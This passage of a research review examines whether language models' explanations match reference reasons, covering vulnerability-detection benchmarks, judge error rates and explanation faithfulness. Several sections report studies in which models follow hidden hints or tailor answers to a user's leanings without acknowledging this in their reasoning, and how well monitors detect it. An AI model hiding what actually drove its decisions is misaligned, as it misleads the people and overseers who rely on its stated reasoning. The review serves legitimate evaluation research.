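| Decision correct | 1,669 | 725 | 2,394 |
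| Decision wrong | 45 | 2,121 | 2,166 |
| Total | 1,714 | 2,846 | 4,560 |

Lu and colleagues report that 2,394 of the 4,560 decisions were correct, that 725 of those had mismatched reasons, and that there were 2,846 mismatches in all. The other counts follow by subtraction.

Two different rates use the 1,669 cases in which everything was right:

| Rate | What it measures | In this study |
|---|---|---|
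| Conditional rate | Matching reasons among correct decisions | 1,669/2,394 = 69.7% |
| Joint rate | Correct decisions with matching reasons among all cases | 1,669/4,560 = 36.6% |

The joint rate is how often the model gets both the decision and the reason right. It equals accuracy times the conditional rate, here 52.5% × 69.7%. The conditional rate excludes cases the model decided wrongly, so a model can score well on it by finding only the easy faults. For example, a model that found one of 100 faults and explained it correctly would have a conditional rate of 100% and a joint rate of 1% on those faults.

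Correct decisions with wrong reasons are common partly because a yes-or-no decision has only two possible values, while a piece of code has many possible faults. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* gives an example in which the model's reason was nearly right. A C function removes an entry from a cache. Because of an outdated comment, the model treated one of the function's calls as freeing the entry's memory and reported that the next line uses that memory after it is freed. The function does have a fault of this type, but further down, where it frees the entry and then writes the entry's name to a log.

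The opposite case, a wrong decision with matching reasons, is rare in this study (45 outputs). For example, a model might describe a fault step by step and then conclude that the code is safe.

### What the 30.3% covers

In the study, 725 of 2,394 correct decisions, or 30.3%, had mismatched reasons. The ten models ranged from small open ones to xAI's Grok-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of mismatched reasons was 34.6% with a basic prompt and 26.1% with a prompt that named the type of weakness to look for. Grok-4's share with the basic prompt was 30.5%, little better than average. These models worked without tools. In a separate exploratory test, Lu and colleagues tried Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that can search a whole project. The agents' reasoning F1 scores were 78% and 81%, respectively.

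The ten models scored much lower when their reasons also had to match. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of about 60–65% on decisions alone, but about 29–50% under the stricter rule. Some drop is almost inevitable, because the stricter rule can only remove true positives. Half of the samples are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every sample would get an F1 of 67%, which is higher than these three models' scores on decisions alone.

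The gap was larger for a small model. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable samples, but its recall was below 10% when the reasons had to match. Fewer than one in eight of its correct alarms therefore named the right fault.

That calculation uses only vulnerable code, but the 30.3% must also include decisions about repaired code. Ten models, each given two prompts for 114 vulnerable samples, produce 2,280 outputs on vulnerable code. Since 2,394 decisions were correct, at least 114 must be "not vulnerable" decisions about repaired code. The real number is probably several hundred, because the models missed many faults.

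A root-cause match is hard to interpret when a model correctly answers "not vulnerable". The model might describe the repair, which could reasonably count as a match, or it might write that it found nothing wrong, which names no cause. The reasoning F1 doesn't use the judge's verdict in these cases, but the 30.3% includes them.

The share of correct alarms with wrong reasons could vary widely depending on how the judge graded the "not vulnerable" decisions. Suppose 1,600 of the correct decisions were alarms about vulnerable code and 794 were "not vulnerable" decisions about repaired code. If the judge returned MATCH for all 794, the 725 mismatches would all belong to alarms, and 45% of correct alarms would have the wrong reasons. If it returned MISMATCH for half of the 794, only 328 mismatches would belong to alarms, or about 21%. A joint table of decisions and judge verdicts for vulnerable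 code alone would give the actual percentage.

Alarms about repaired code cause a different problem because they may concern something other than the repaired fault. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of this kind of scoring in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. In their lenient mode, an alarm about repaired code counts as a false positive only if the reasons still name the repaired fault, and as a true negative otherwise. In their strict mode, they tell the model to ignore the unrelated issue and analyse the code again, for up to four rounds.

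Lu and colleagues similarly exempt alarms that leave out the repaired fault, but this conflicts with their general rule that a different cause is a mismatch. The exemption probably made little difference, because the joint table shows that it could have applied to at most 45 outputs.

Lu and colleagues also read a joint rate as a conditional one. For every model, fewer than 30% of pairs had matching reasons on both the vulnerable and the repaired version. That is a share of all pairs, including those where the model never identified the vulnerability, but they conclude from it that a model that has identified a vulnerability fails to understand the repair more than 70% of the time. If a model explained the fault in 40 pairs out of 100 and explained both versions in 28, it would have understood the repair in 28 of those 40, or 70%.

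### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

Applying the error rates from the experts' audit (9% of MISMATCHes and 1.5% of MATCHes) to all 4,560 outputs gives an estimate of GPT-5's mistakes as a judge:

| | Reasons truly match | Reasons truly don't match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge returned MATCH | 1,688 | 26 | 1,714 |
| Judge returned MISMATCH | 256 | 2,590 | 2,846 |
| Total | 1,944 | 2,616 | 4,560 |

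By this estimate, the judge rejected 256 of 1,944 truly matching explanations, or about 13%, and accepted about 1% of the others.

The estimate assumes that the audit's error rates are shares of the judge's own verdicts, which fits how Lu and colleagues drew the sample. If the rates were instead shares of the outputs that the experts placed in each group, the judge would have rejected only 1.5% of matching explanations and accepted 9% of the others, making it lenient rather than strict. Even if the assumption holds, the 9% comes from only 18 mistakes, so the 13% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 19%.

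The effect on the 30.3% depends on how many of the judge's mistakes involved correct decisions, which the audit doesn't show. If all 256 wrongly rejected explanations came with correct decisions, only 469 of the 725 mismatches would be real, and the rate would be about 20%. If none of them did, and all 26 wrongly accepted explanations came with correct decisions, the rate would be about 31%. The true figure may well be towards the lower end, because a model that wrongly calls vulnerable code safe is unlikely to have described the code's fault correctly.

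### Rewriting the code but keeping the fault

Lu and colleagues also tested whether correct explanations stay correct when the code changes in ways unrelated to the fault. They took 100 programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small test programs, and removed comments and names that gave away the answer. They then renamed variables, added code that never runs and made other changes that kept each program's behaviour the same, leaving the faulty lines untouched. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two authors checked that its meaning hadn't changed.

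The ten models' average reasoning F1 fell from 53.5% to 26.8% with the basic prompt, and from 62.0% to 47.5% with the prompt that named the type of weakness. The paper gives these drops as "26.7%" and "14.5%", but they are percentage points, and the first is a loss of about half the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% to 23% with the basic prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model to improve with the more specific prompt, from 51% to 58%. Its outputs showed that it had recognised the artificial changes. But its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, so part of the gain may simply come from flagging more cases.

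These results are good evidence that many correct answers depended on surface features, at least in small artificial programs. They don't show which part of the answer failed, because reasoning F1 falls whether a model changes its decision or keeps its decision but gives a different reason. Comparing the joint tables before and after the rewriting would separate the two cases.

### Lucky hits

In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) grade a model's reasons only when it correctly flags vulnerable code, which avoids the problem with correct "not vulnerable" decisions. They call a correct flag with the wrong reasons a "lucky hit". Their test set has 100 vulnerable Python functions, each paired with its repaired version. A GPT-4.1 judge compares the model's explanation with the public record of the vulnerability and the repair, checking the type of fault, the code involved, the root cause and how an attacker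 could exploit it.

One of the functions publishes a draft document after checking whether the user may publish in general, but not whether they may publish that particular draft. Other functions in the same project do pass the draft to the permission check, so the omission is much easier to notice when the rest of the project is visible. When the models failed to explain a fault correctly, they often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the real fault was. A model that flagged the publishing function for that reason would be correct only by luck.

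Sun and Meng compared two methods. In one, the model sees only the function. In the other, called DREA, the model plans an investigation and a smaller model searches the project for the evidence it asks for. The results for the 100 vulnerable functions were:

| Model | Method | Correct detections | With matching reasons | Conditional rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 59% | 23% |
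| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DREA | 80 | 36 | 45% | 36% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 54% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7 | DREA | 59 | 32 | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 74% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | DREA | 53 | 36 | 68% | 36% |

With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 found and correctly explained 36 faults instead of 23. Its conditional rate fell from 59% to 45%, which could be read as worse reasoning. The rate fell because correct detections more than doubled, and most of the additional ones were lucky hits, which rose from 16 to 44.

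Sun and Meng suggest that the additional detections were harder cases. This is plausible, but the totals don't show whether DREA also changed the explanations for faults that the model had already found. Comparing the explanations on functions that both methods flagged would help to check this. The fall may also be partly due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −33 to +5 points if the two groups of detections are treated as independent.

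Users don't know in advance which reports are correct, so neither rate describes the full set they receive. DeepSeek-V3.2 also flagged repaired functions, 32 when given the function alone and 45 with DREA. Someone who read every report would find 23 fully correct ones out of 71 without DREA, and 36 out of 125 with it. DREA therefore adds 54 reports to read and 13 correct explanations. The extra reading might be worthwhile in a thorough security audit but not for a team that already has too many alerts.

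With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 have the same joint rate, 36%. DeepSeek has higher recall, 80% compared with 53%, but the net difference consists entirely of correct decisions with wrong reasons. DeepSeek also flagged 45 repaired functions, compared with 28 for GPT-5.2. The joint rate alone isn't enough to choose between them because it leaves out how many misleading reports come with the correct ones.

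In all six set-ups, the model flagged at least as many repaired functions as it had lucky hits on vulnerable ones. A general tendency to flag functions could therefore explain all the lucky hits, even if the model noticed nothing about the documented faults.

Two security researchers checked the judge on 50 cases. They agreed with it 96% and 94% of the time, and with each other 92% of the time. This supports the overall pattern, but there were only about eight cases for each of the six set-ups, too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for DREA and the function-only method.

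### Twenty explanations about simulation code

A model can have good evidence for its decision and still misdiagnose the cause. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave models programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow. They had added a small defect to half of the programs, such as a reversed sign, that made the physics wrong but didn't stop the program from running. The models read the code and could then run it before deciding whether it was valid.

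In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran a faulty program and saw that the results contained invalid numbers. It correctly judged the program invalid but blamed the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which had no error. The real defect was a reversed sign in another line.

Berman and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade the reasons given for 488 correct "invalid" decisions. They left out correct decisions about valid programs because those have no defect to name. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash named no real defect in 31% of its explanations and made a false claim about the code in 21%. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect in every explanation and made false claims in 3% to 5%. The problem can therefore become much smaller as models improve, at least on short textbook programs.

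An expert then graded 20 of the explanations without seeing the judge's answers. The expert's answers matched the judge's in 19 cases on whether the explanation named a real defect, and in 18 on whether it contained a false claim. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement on false claims runs from 70% to 97%.

Both disagreements about false claims involved Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge found false claims in 6 of its 10 explanations and the expert in 4, so the judge may be biased against this older model, and its published rate of 21% may be too high. But with two of only six findings wrong, the true share of wrong findings could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. That range is too wide to determine how much to correct the published rate.

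### What if the model found a different flaw?

Sun and Meng count an explanation as wrong if it describes a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one. This makes grading consistent, but it can penalise a real discovery. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) describes testing OpenAI's o3 on a known flaw and finding a different, previously unknown flaw among its reports. A judge that compared that report with the known flaw would have marked it as a mismatch, even though the new flaw was real.

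This objection is less serious for the simulation programs than for real software because the researchers created the defects themselves and had working versions for comparison.

A different reason can also be sensible given the model's input and still be wrong. Li and colleagues describe a function that reads 12 bytes from a message. GPT-4o produced a warning that the message might be shorter. In the real program, the message is always at least 12 bytes long, but the code given to GPT-4o didn't show this.

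Someone who checked mismatched explanations by hand could sort them into four groups:

| Finding | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The documented fault in other words | A match that the judge missed |
| A different fault that is real | A valid reason, but the documented fault is still missed |
| A concern that other parts of the program rule out | A wrong reason, possibly due to missing context |
| A false claim about the code shown | A wrong reason |

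Lu and colleagues had experts read 200 mismatched outputs and sort the errors into 12 kinds. None of the kinds is for real flaws missing from the reference, although some such flaws could have been counted under the kind for models that looked at the wrong part of the code. A random sample of 200 from the 725 mismatches with correct decisions would estimate the share of each group to within about seven percentage points. If 10% of the 725 described other real faults, the 30.3% figure would fall to about 27%.

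The work would be slow, because reading the code may not be enough to confirm that an undocumented fault is real. Someone might have to trigger the fault or ask the developers. The reader would also need to check cases where the model flagged repaired code. If a second fault survived the repair, the model was right to flag the function, and the case belongs in a different row of the joint table.

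Another approach checks the explanation against the code instead of a reference. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* has the model fill in a structured record of each step, such as where the program allocates, frees and uses a piece of memory. A mixture of ordinary code and language-model calls then checks each entry. An explanation can pass this test if it describes a real fault other than the one in the reference. The method found flawed reasoning about as often behind correct decisions as behind incorrect ones. So far, it covers only faults that can be described as a sequence of such steps.

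The same paper reports a hand audit of four models' ordinary explanations. According to its summary, about 60% of correct decisions came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. In the detailed results, however, 55% to 61% is the share of cited outside facts, such as earlier vulnerability reports, that were wrong. One model cited such facts in 44% of its answers, and the other three did so in 2% or fewer. Unverifiable claims appeared in 19% to 34% of answers, depending on the model. The 60% may therefore not be a share of correct decisions, so it isn't safe to compare with the 30.3%.

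When a model reports a real fault other than the documented one, checking the report by hand or against the code would not show whether the model could also have found the documented fault. An evaluator has to ask the model again to find out, as Li and colleagues do for repaired code in their strict mode.

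## What a matching reason does not show

A match means the judge found that the explanation and its reference give the same grounds. Even a perfect match does not show that the reason is true, that it supports the decision, that it led the model to the decision, or that it will help the person who acts on it.

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Federal rules bar families with net assets above $100,000, and they separately bar families that own a home suitable to live in. Both rules exclude this family. Google's Gemma-4-12B, asked to explain the denial, wrote that the family's assets exceed the limit. Suppose the reference gives the same reason. The last row of the table is Arunkumar's case, and the other rows change its facts:

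| Missing property | What went wrong despite the perfect match |
|---|---|
| Truth | The model and the reference writer both overlooked a $20,000 debt, and the family's net assets are only $90,000 |
| Support for the decision | The model and the reference both cite savings of $60,000, which the family does have, but the limit is $100,000 |
| Faithfulness | The model made the decision itself, and would have approved the same application under a different surname |
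| Usefulness | The family brings its assets under the limit, reapplies, and is denied again because it owns a home |

The denial is correct in every row, because the family owns a suitable home. Neither the decision score nor the reason match would reveal a problem.

### Is the reason true?

A match is evidence of truth only if the reference is right and detailed enough to exclude false accounts. Even with such a reference, a judge can pass a false explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the evaluated model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer. In one case, the evaluated model claimed that zero bytes inside a string would make the program set aside too little memory for two copies of it. All three jurors accepted this. The claim was false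 because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same zero byte. For a string of length *n*, the program sets aside 2*n* + 1 bytes, which is enough for two copies and the final zero byte.

Across three evaluated models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It used the middle grade, "partially correct", more than twice as often as people did.

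VERA, the method in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* that checks a structured record against the code, avoids relying on a reference. The evaluated model's record has four parts: the pointers and memory operations it sees, the state of each pointer along each path through the code, the types of fault it finds, and its verdict. VERA then runs eight checks on the record. For the C function described earlier, where an outdated comment led a model to blame the wrong call for freeing a cache entry, three of them find something wrong:

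- Ordinary code lists the memory operations in the source and compares them with the record, which leaves out both of the real calls that free memory.
- A language model looks for assumptions that the code doesn't back up, and flags the claim that the first call frees the entry.
- Ordinary code finds that the record changes the entry from "allocated" to "freed" at a call that frees nothing.

The other checks test for undeclared paths, code that can never run, skipped steps, mistakes about pointers to the same memory, and verdicts that contradict the record.

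To test VERA, the researchers planted errors in otherwise sound records. Ordinary code caught every planted error in path labels, state changes and verdicts, but only 53% to 68% of those in the list of pointers and operations. The check most directly aimed at mistakes like trusting the outdated comment uses a language model to look for unfounded assumptions. It was unreliable, catching 20% to 55% of planted errors with GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-V3 and at least 90% with Mistral Large.

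In the paper's detailed results, an ordinary judge found no error in 86.8% of the cases where VERA's code-based checks found one. The claim in the paper's summary is different, that VERA exposes 87% of the reasoning errors that ordinary judges miss. Even the 86.8% figure is hard to interpret, because the models wrote a free-form explanation for the judge and a structured record for VERA, so some errors may exist only in the record. The paper's table of how often the two methods agreed also implies a lower figure, at most 59% to 78% depending on the judge.

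VERA receives only part of each program, so it can't confirm what functions defined elsewhere do. It has been tried on five kinds of memory and resource faults in C and C++. Moderation decisions and legal judgments usually have no source text that a program could check in the same way.

### Does it support the decision?

A true reason may have no bearing on the decision. For decisions made by fixed rules, Arunkumar's definitions give an exact test. Let *x* be the application and *D* the rule system, which returns "allow" or "deny". A set of facts *S* from the application is sufficient for the denial if

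*D*(*y*) = deny for every possible application *y* that shares the facts *S* with *x*

A reason passes this test if the answer is always "deny" when the cited facts stay the same and everything else varies. Net assets above the limit pass, but savings of $60,000 fail because another family could have the same savings, own no home and qualify. Arunkumar's simplified version of the housing rules has only 2,304 possible applications, so a computer can try them all, but nobody can do that for a moderation policy that depends on words such as "intolerant".

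When the reasons are free text, a judge has to assess whether the conclusion follows from them. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests how well judges assess whether each step is consistent with what comes before it and whether the reasoning leaves out anything essential. *C2-Faith* calls both properties "faithfulness", although an argument can fully support an answer without having produced it.

An explanation can also contradict its own decision. In the vulnerability report mentioned earlier, the model set a pointer to NULL, which means it points to nothing, and used it in the next step, but marked the code as free of null-pointer faults. If the reference described that fault, a judge that compared only the causes would return a match. VERA's verdict check failed 50% to 69% of the records from each of six models. Some of these failures may come from the unfamiliar format, since a record also fails if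 it omits the step behind a claim.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Their example is a court that receives a prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the court may rely on reasoning the model never used, which they suggest may be the worst outcome.

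Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-written labels to test faithfulness, because such labels show what a model should have done. Reference reasons have the same limitation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that also distinguishes describing how the model decided from giving the correct argument for the task. Reason match measures whether the model gave the correct argument.

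Explanations can also improve people's decisions without showing how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

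They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's real process. They would rather know how faithful explanations are for a particular task or type of input.

### Changing a hidden cue

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and the prompt adds that an expert thinks the answer is B. The model picks B because of the expert's opinion, then writes out the textbook argument for B, which matches the reference even though it had no part in the choice.

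Researchers test for this by adding and removing the cue. They usually point it at a wrong answer, X, so that they can tell when a model follows it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) measures the cue's effect as

P(answer = X | cue) − P(answer = X | no cue)

The second term is needed because models tend to favour the first few options even without the cue. If a model picks X 70% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, the effect is 50 percentage points. About 20 of every 70 X answers given with the cue would probably have been X without it, so an explanation that leaves out the cue isn't necessarily unfaithful.

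Turpin, Michael and colleagues popularised this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which found that models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites this earlier work as finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint as little as 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

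Young then tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. A judge that grades stated reasons usually sees the final answer, where mentions were much rarer. A keyword search doesn't show whether a model admitted using the hint or merely mentioned it.

Cues can also be less obvious than an expert's opinion. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed the user's own leanings, either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as emails. Gema and colleagues checked whether the answer took the user's side, and whether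 the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor it. The share of answers that followed the preference without recording the decision is

unrecorded share = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that record it)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those record the decision, the unrecorded share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers. In all 15 models, this share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool. Each question had two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

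Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had to choose between launching a system immediately and inspecting safety evidence first. Tafveez took cases where a model had skipped the inspection, changed one detail, and asked again:

| Change to the prompt | Decisions that changed | New explanations that mentioned it |
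|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| A named report may exist, instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| Chance of a problem rises to 70% (Sonnet 4.6 only) | 30% | 92–97% |

The explanations were a good guide to the effect of cost but a poor guide to the effect of presentation. The figures show what can change a decision, not how often it does, because Tafveez chose cases where a change could matter. The second row covers only 25 cases per model, and the new wording changed more than just the mention of a report.

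The third row is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness. A model can account for a higher risk and still decide that inspecting costs too much. An explanation that mentions the risk is then accurate, even though the risk didn't change the decision.

### Why reading the explanation is not enough

Two models could write the same explanation, word for word, even though one reached its decision by the steps it describes and the other followed a hint and added the steps afterwards. A judge that sees only the text must give both the same verdict on faithfulness, so it is wrong about one of them. A better judge would have the same problem, because, as Li, Ma and colleagues put it, faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation behind it.

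A judge can still do better than chance if faithful and unfaithful explanations tend to read differently. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much a reader can learn from the text about which steps mattered. They stopped a small model at each step of a mathematics solution and had it finish 50 times from there. A step mattered if it made the model much more likely to reach its original answer.

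In one geometry problem, the model twice checked its work for mistakes. The first time, it reconsidered the problem setup, and its chance of reaching the final answer didn't change. The second time, it reconsidered the coordinates of point A, found a sign error, and its chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two steps were worded similarly. Judges without special training were poor at telling which steps mattered. The best one achieved about a ninth of the attainable score on one set of problems and a sixth on another. Training helped much more on solutions with a wrong final answer than on those with a right one.

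*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that language-model judges are the best available detectors of unfaithful reasoning overall, but perform worse when the model's answer is wrong. Its reference labels come from human annotators, who, like the judges, had to infer the process from the text. Jacovi and Goldberg would object that people can't supply such labels.

Gema and colleagues also tested how well another model could spot tailored answers. They report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen tailored answer a higher score than a randomly chosen untailored one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. GPT-5.6 Luna's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73 with the full transcript. Including the chain of thought raised its AUROC by at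 most 0.02.

Changing the input can show whether a fact affects the decision, which reading alone can't. The code-rewriting test by Lu and colleagues did this for surface features. To test a stated reason, an evaluator can change the fact it cites and leave everything else alone. In a paired vulnerability test, for instance, the repair removes the documented fault. If a model cites that fault in the vulnerable version but still flags the repaired one, the fault may not have been why it flagged the vulnerable version.

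The test can mislead when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a model denies the family's housing application because of the family's assets. An evaluator lowers the assets, and the model denies the application again because of the home. The original explanation may have been faithful even though changing the cited fact made no difference. Changing each fact separately and then both together would help, since the model should approve the application only when both have changed.

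An evaluator also has to think of a factor before testing it. A model that passes a test for surnames may still be influenced by postcodes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that faithfulness has no directly observable gold standard, and that current measures capture different notions of it. A good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

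Researchers with access to a model's internals can intervene on those instead. Li, Ma and colleagues found a pattern of activity in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model associated with identifying a vulnerability in its reasoning. Suppressing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns. This suggests that the pattern has some influence on the verdict, but it is far from enough to confirm a whole explanation.

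### Does it help the person who acts on it?

The family in the housing example received a true reason that fully supported the denial, but it didn't help them because nobody mentioned the home. Arunkumar measured how often this happens with 20 models and seven rule systems covering computer access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. The rules determined each decision and the models only explained it, so there is no question of what led a model to its decision.

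Arunkumar's measure, recourse validity, reverses the test for support. It varies the facts the explanation cites and holds everything else fixed. The explanation passes if some change to those facts would get the request allowed. Changes to facts that define the request don't count, because asking for a different kind of aid doesn't solve the original problem.

An explanation passes only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every sufficient reason for the denial. The family's two reasons are {assets} and {home}. Citing only assets misses the second reason, while citing both facts covers both. If the reasons were {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, changing *a* alone could be enough. Such overlap was uncommon. In six of the seven rule systems, citing a single reason was not enough in at least 95% of the denials that had two or more. These percentages give every possible combination of facts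 equal weight, so they don't show how often this happens to real applicants.

Arunkumar tested whether correct explanations of denials were more likely to help the person. For denials with several reasons, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. For denials with a single reason, it was 0.93 on small open models, because the correct reason is then the one to fix. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete reason, 37% would have left the person denied.

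Judges missed the same problem when asked about correctness. Three judges received the rules, the case and the explanation, and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. One question was whether the stated reasons were true of the case. Another was whether the request would be allowed if the person changed the facts named as reasons and nothing else.

| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC of the correctness rating | AUROC of the outcome rating |
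|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Both AUROC columns measure how well the rating separates explanations that would help from those that wouldn't. Asking about the outcome made a large difference for the two stronger judges. The third judge remained unreliable, and Arunkumar could tell only because the rules gave the exact answer for every case.

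The failure occurred mainly in smaller models. For denials with several reasons, 23% to 70% of explanations from models with 8 to 21 billion parameters could help, compared with 92% to 99% for the five frontier models. With four or more separate reasons, the frontier models' average fell to 84%. The default prompt called for a short note for an audit log, which does little to encourage a complete answer. Adding an instruction to name every rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that started below 90%.

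This is a reason to measure recall against a complete reference instead of checking for a single match. The share of reasons that an explanation covered in full predicted whether the explanation would help, with an AUROC of 0.73. If the reference lists both the assets and the home, Gemma's explanation scores 50% for recall, which shows that it omitted one of them.

An explanation that passes Arunkumar's test may still not lead to a working plan, because the test checks only whether some change to the cited facts would succeed. When Arunkumar applied the exact changes that three small models recommended, they worked in 59% to 64% of the cases that had passed. An applicant also can't do much about some reasons, such as a lifetime ban, though knowing about the ban may save the trouble of reapplying.

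### What a match is still good for

Matching still tests whether a model can identify the right grounds, which is worth knowing. Law examiners similarly mark an argument without knowing how the candidate arrived at it. A model can guess a yes-or-no label correctly half the time, but it is unlikely to guess that `get_conn_text` reads too far in one particular branch. If it names the documented cause in many unfamiliar cases, it can probably find such causes when asked. The cases must be unfamiliar because a model may have memorised the public record of a well-known vulnerability.

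This ability is enough for some uses. For example, a programmer who can confirm the fault in the code doesn't need to know what prompted the model to report it.

Some evidence also links matching with faithfulness. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o rated models' explanations against human-written references. Models with higher ratings tended to score higher on a measure of faithfulness based on interventions in their internal activity. The paper cautions that the sample was small. Larger models tended to write better explanations, so size may account for part of the link.

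The reply is much weaker when someone wants to predict what a model will do next. Suppose a model decides housing applications partly by surname but can also recite the rules. It could cite the right rule for every denial, matching the reference each time, then approve a family with the same assets as one it denied but a different surname.

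## How judges err when they read reasons

A judge can be wrong even about whether two explanations give the same grounds. Comparing a yes-or-no answer with a key takes one step, but to assess an explanation, a judge has to find each claim, check it, see whether it leads to the next one and notice what is missing. If a judge has a 95% chance of assessing each step correctly, independently of the others, it gets all the steps of a ten-step explanation right about 60% of the time. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) say in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct probably can't check the reasoning behind it either.

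Four errors matter most when a judge grades reasons. For the function `get_conn_text`, they could look like this:

| Error | What the judge passes |
|---|---|
| Accepting fluent but false reasoning | A clear, confident account of how `sprintf` overflows the buffer |
| Accepting generic reasons | "The function handles strings unsafely" |
| Missing an omission | A report that names `strncpy` but not the condition that makes it read too far |
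| Letting a correct decision excuse bad reasons | The `sprintf` report, because its "yes" is right |

People can also write text specifically to sway a judge, so scores need extra care when someone stands to gain from a high one.

### Showing the judge the reasoning

Tu and colleagues tested how reasoning affects a judge's verdict on an answer. Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of short factual questions. Ten judges with no reference answer then assessed each answer twice, once on its own and once with the reasoning Qwen3-8B had written before answering.

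Tu and colleagues suggest that weak judges accept some flawed reasoning because it stays coherent after an early mistake. For example, when asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is, Qwen3-8B generated reasoning that placed the song on the wrong album, gave a consistent story about a fan with links to the band, and named the wrong woman.

The table shows how the verdicts changed when judges saw the reasoning. Qwen3-8B also answered the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last three rows are derived from the published error rates.

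| | Qwen3-8B as judge, Natural Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B as judge, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 23.2% | 23.2% | 94.0% |
| Pass rate | 57.8% → 88.0% | 43.0% → 18.8% | 74.0% → 99.0% |
| Agreement with the key | 58.2% → 33.2% | 75.8% → 84.0% | 75.2% → 94.6% |
| Sensitivity | 84% → 96% | 91% → 56% | 76% → 99.8% |
| Specificity | 50% → 14% | 71% → 92% | 60% → 13% |
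| Youden's J | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.48 | 0.36 → 0.13 |

Once the Qwen judge sees the reasoning, it passes nearly every answer on both Natural Questions and GSM8K, and its J falls by almost the same amount on each. Of the 30 wrong GSM8K answers, it passed 12 without the reasoning and 26 with it. Passing nearly everything makes the judge wrong about most answers on Natural Questions, where three-quarters are wrong. On GSM8K, its agreement with the key still rises by 19 points, because 94% of the answers are right and a program that passed them all would have agreed with the key that often.

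On a set of 140 harder mathematics problems, half of them answered correctly, the same judge's agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9% when it saw the reasoning.

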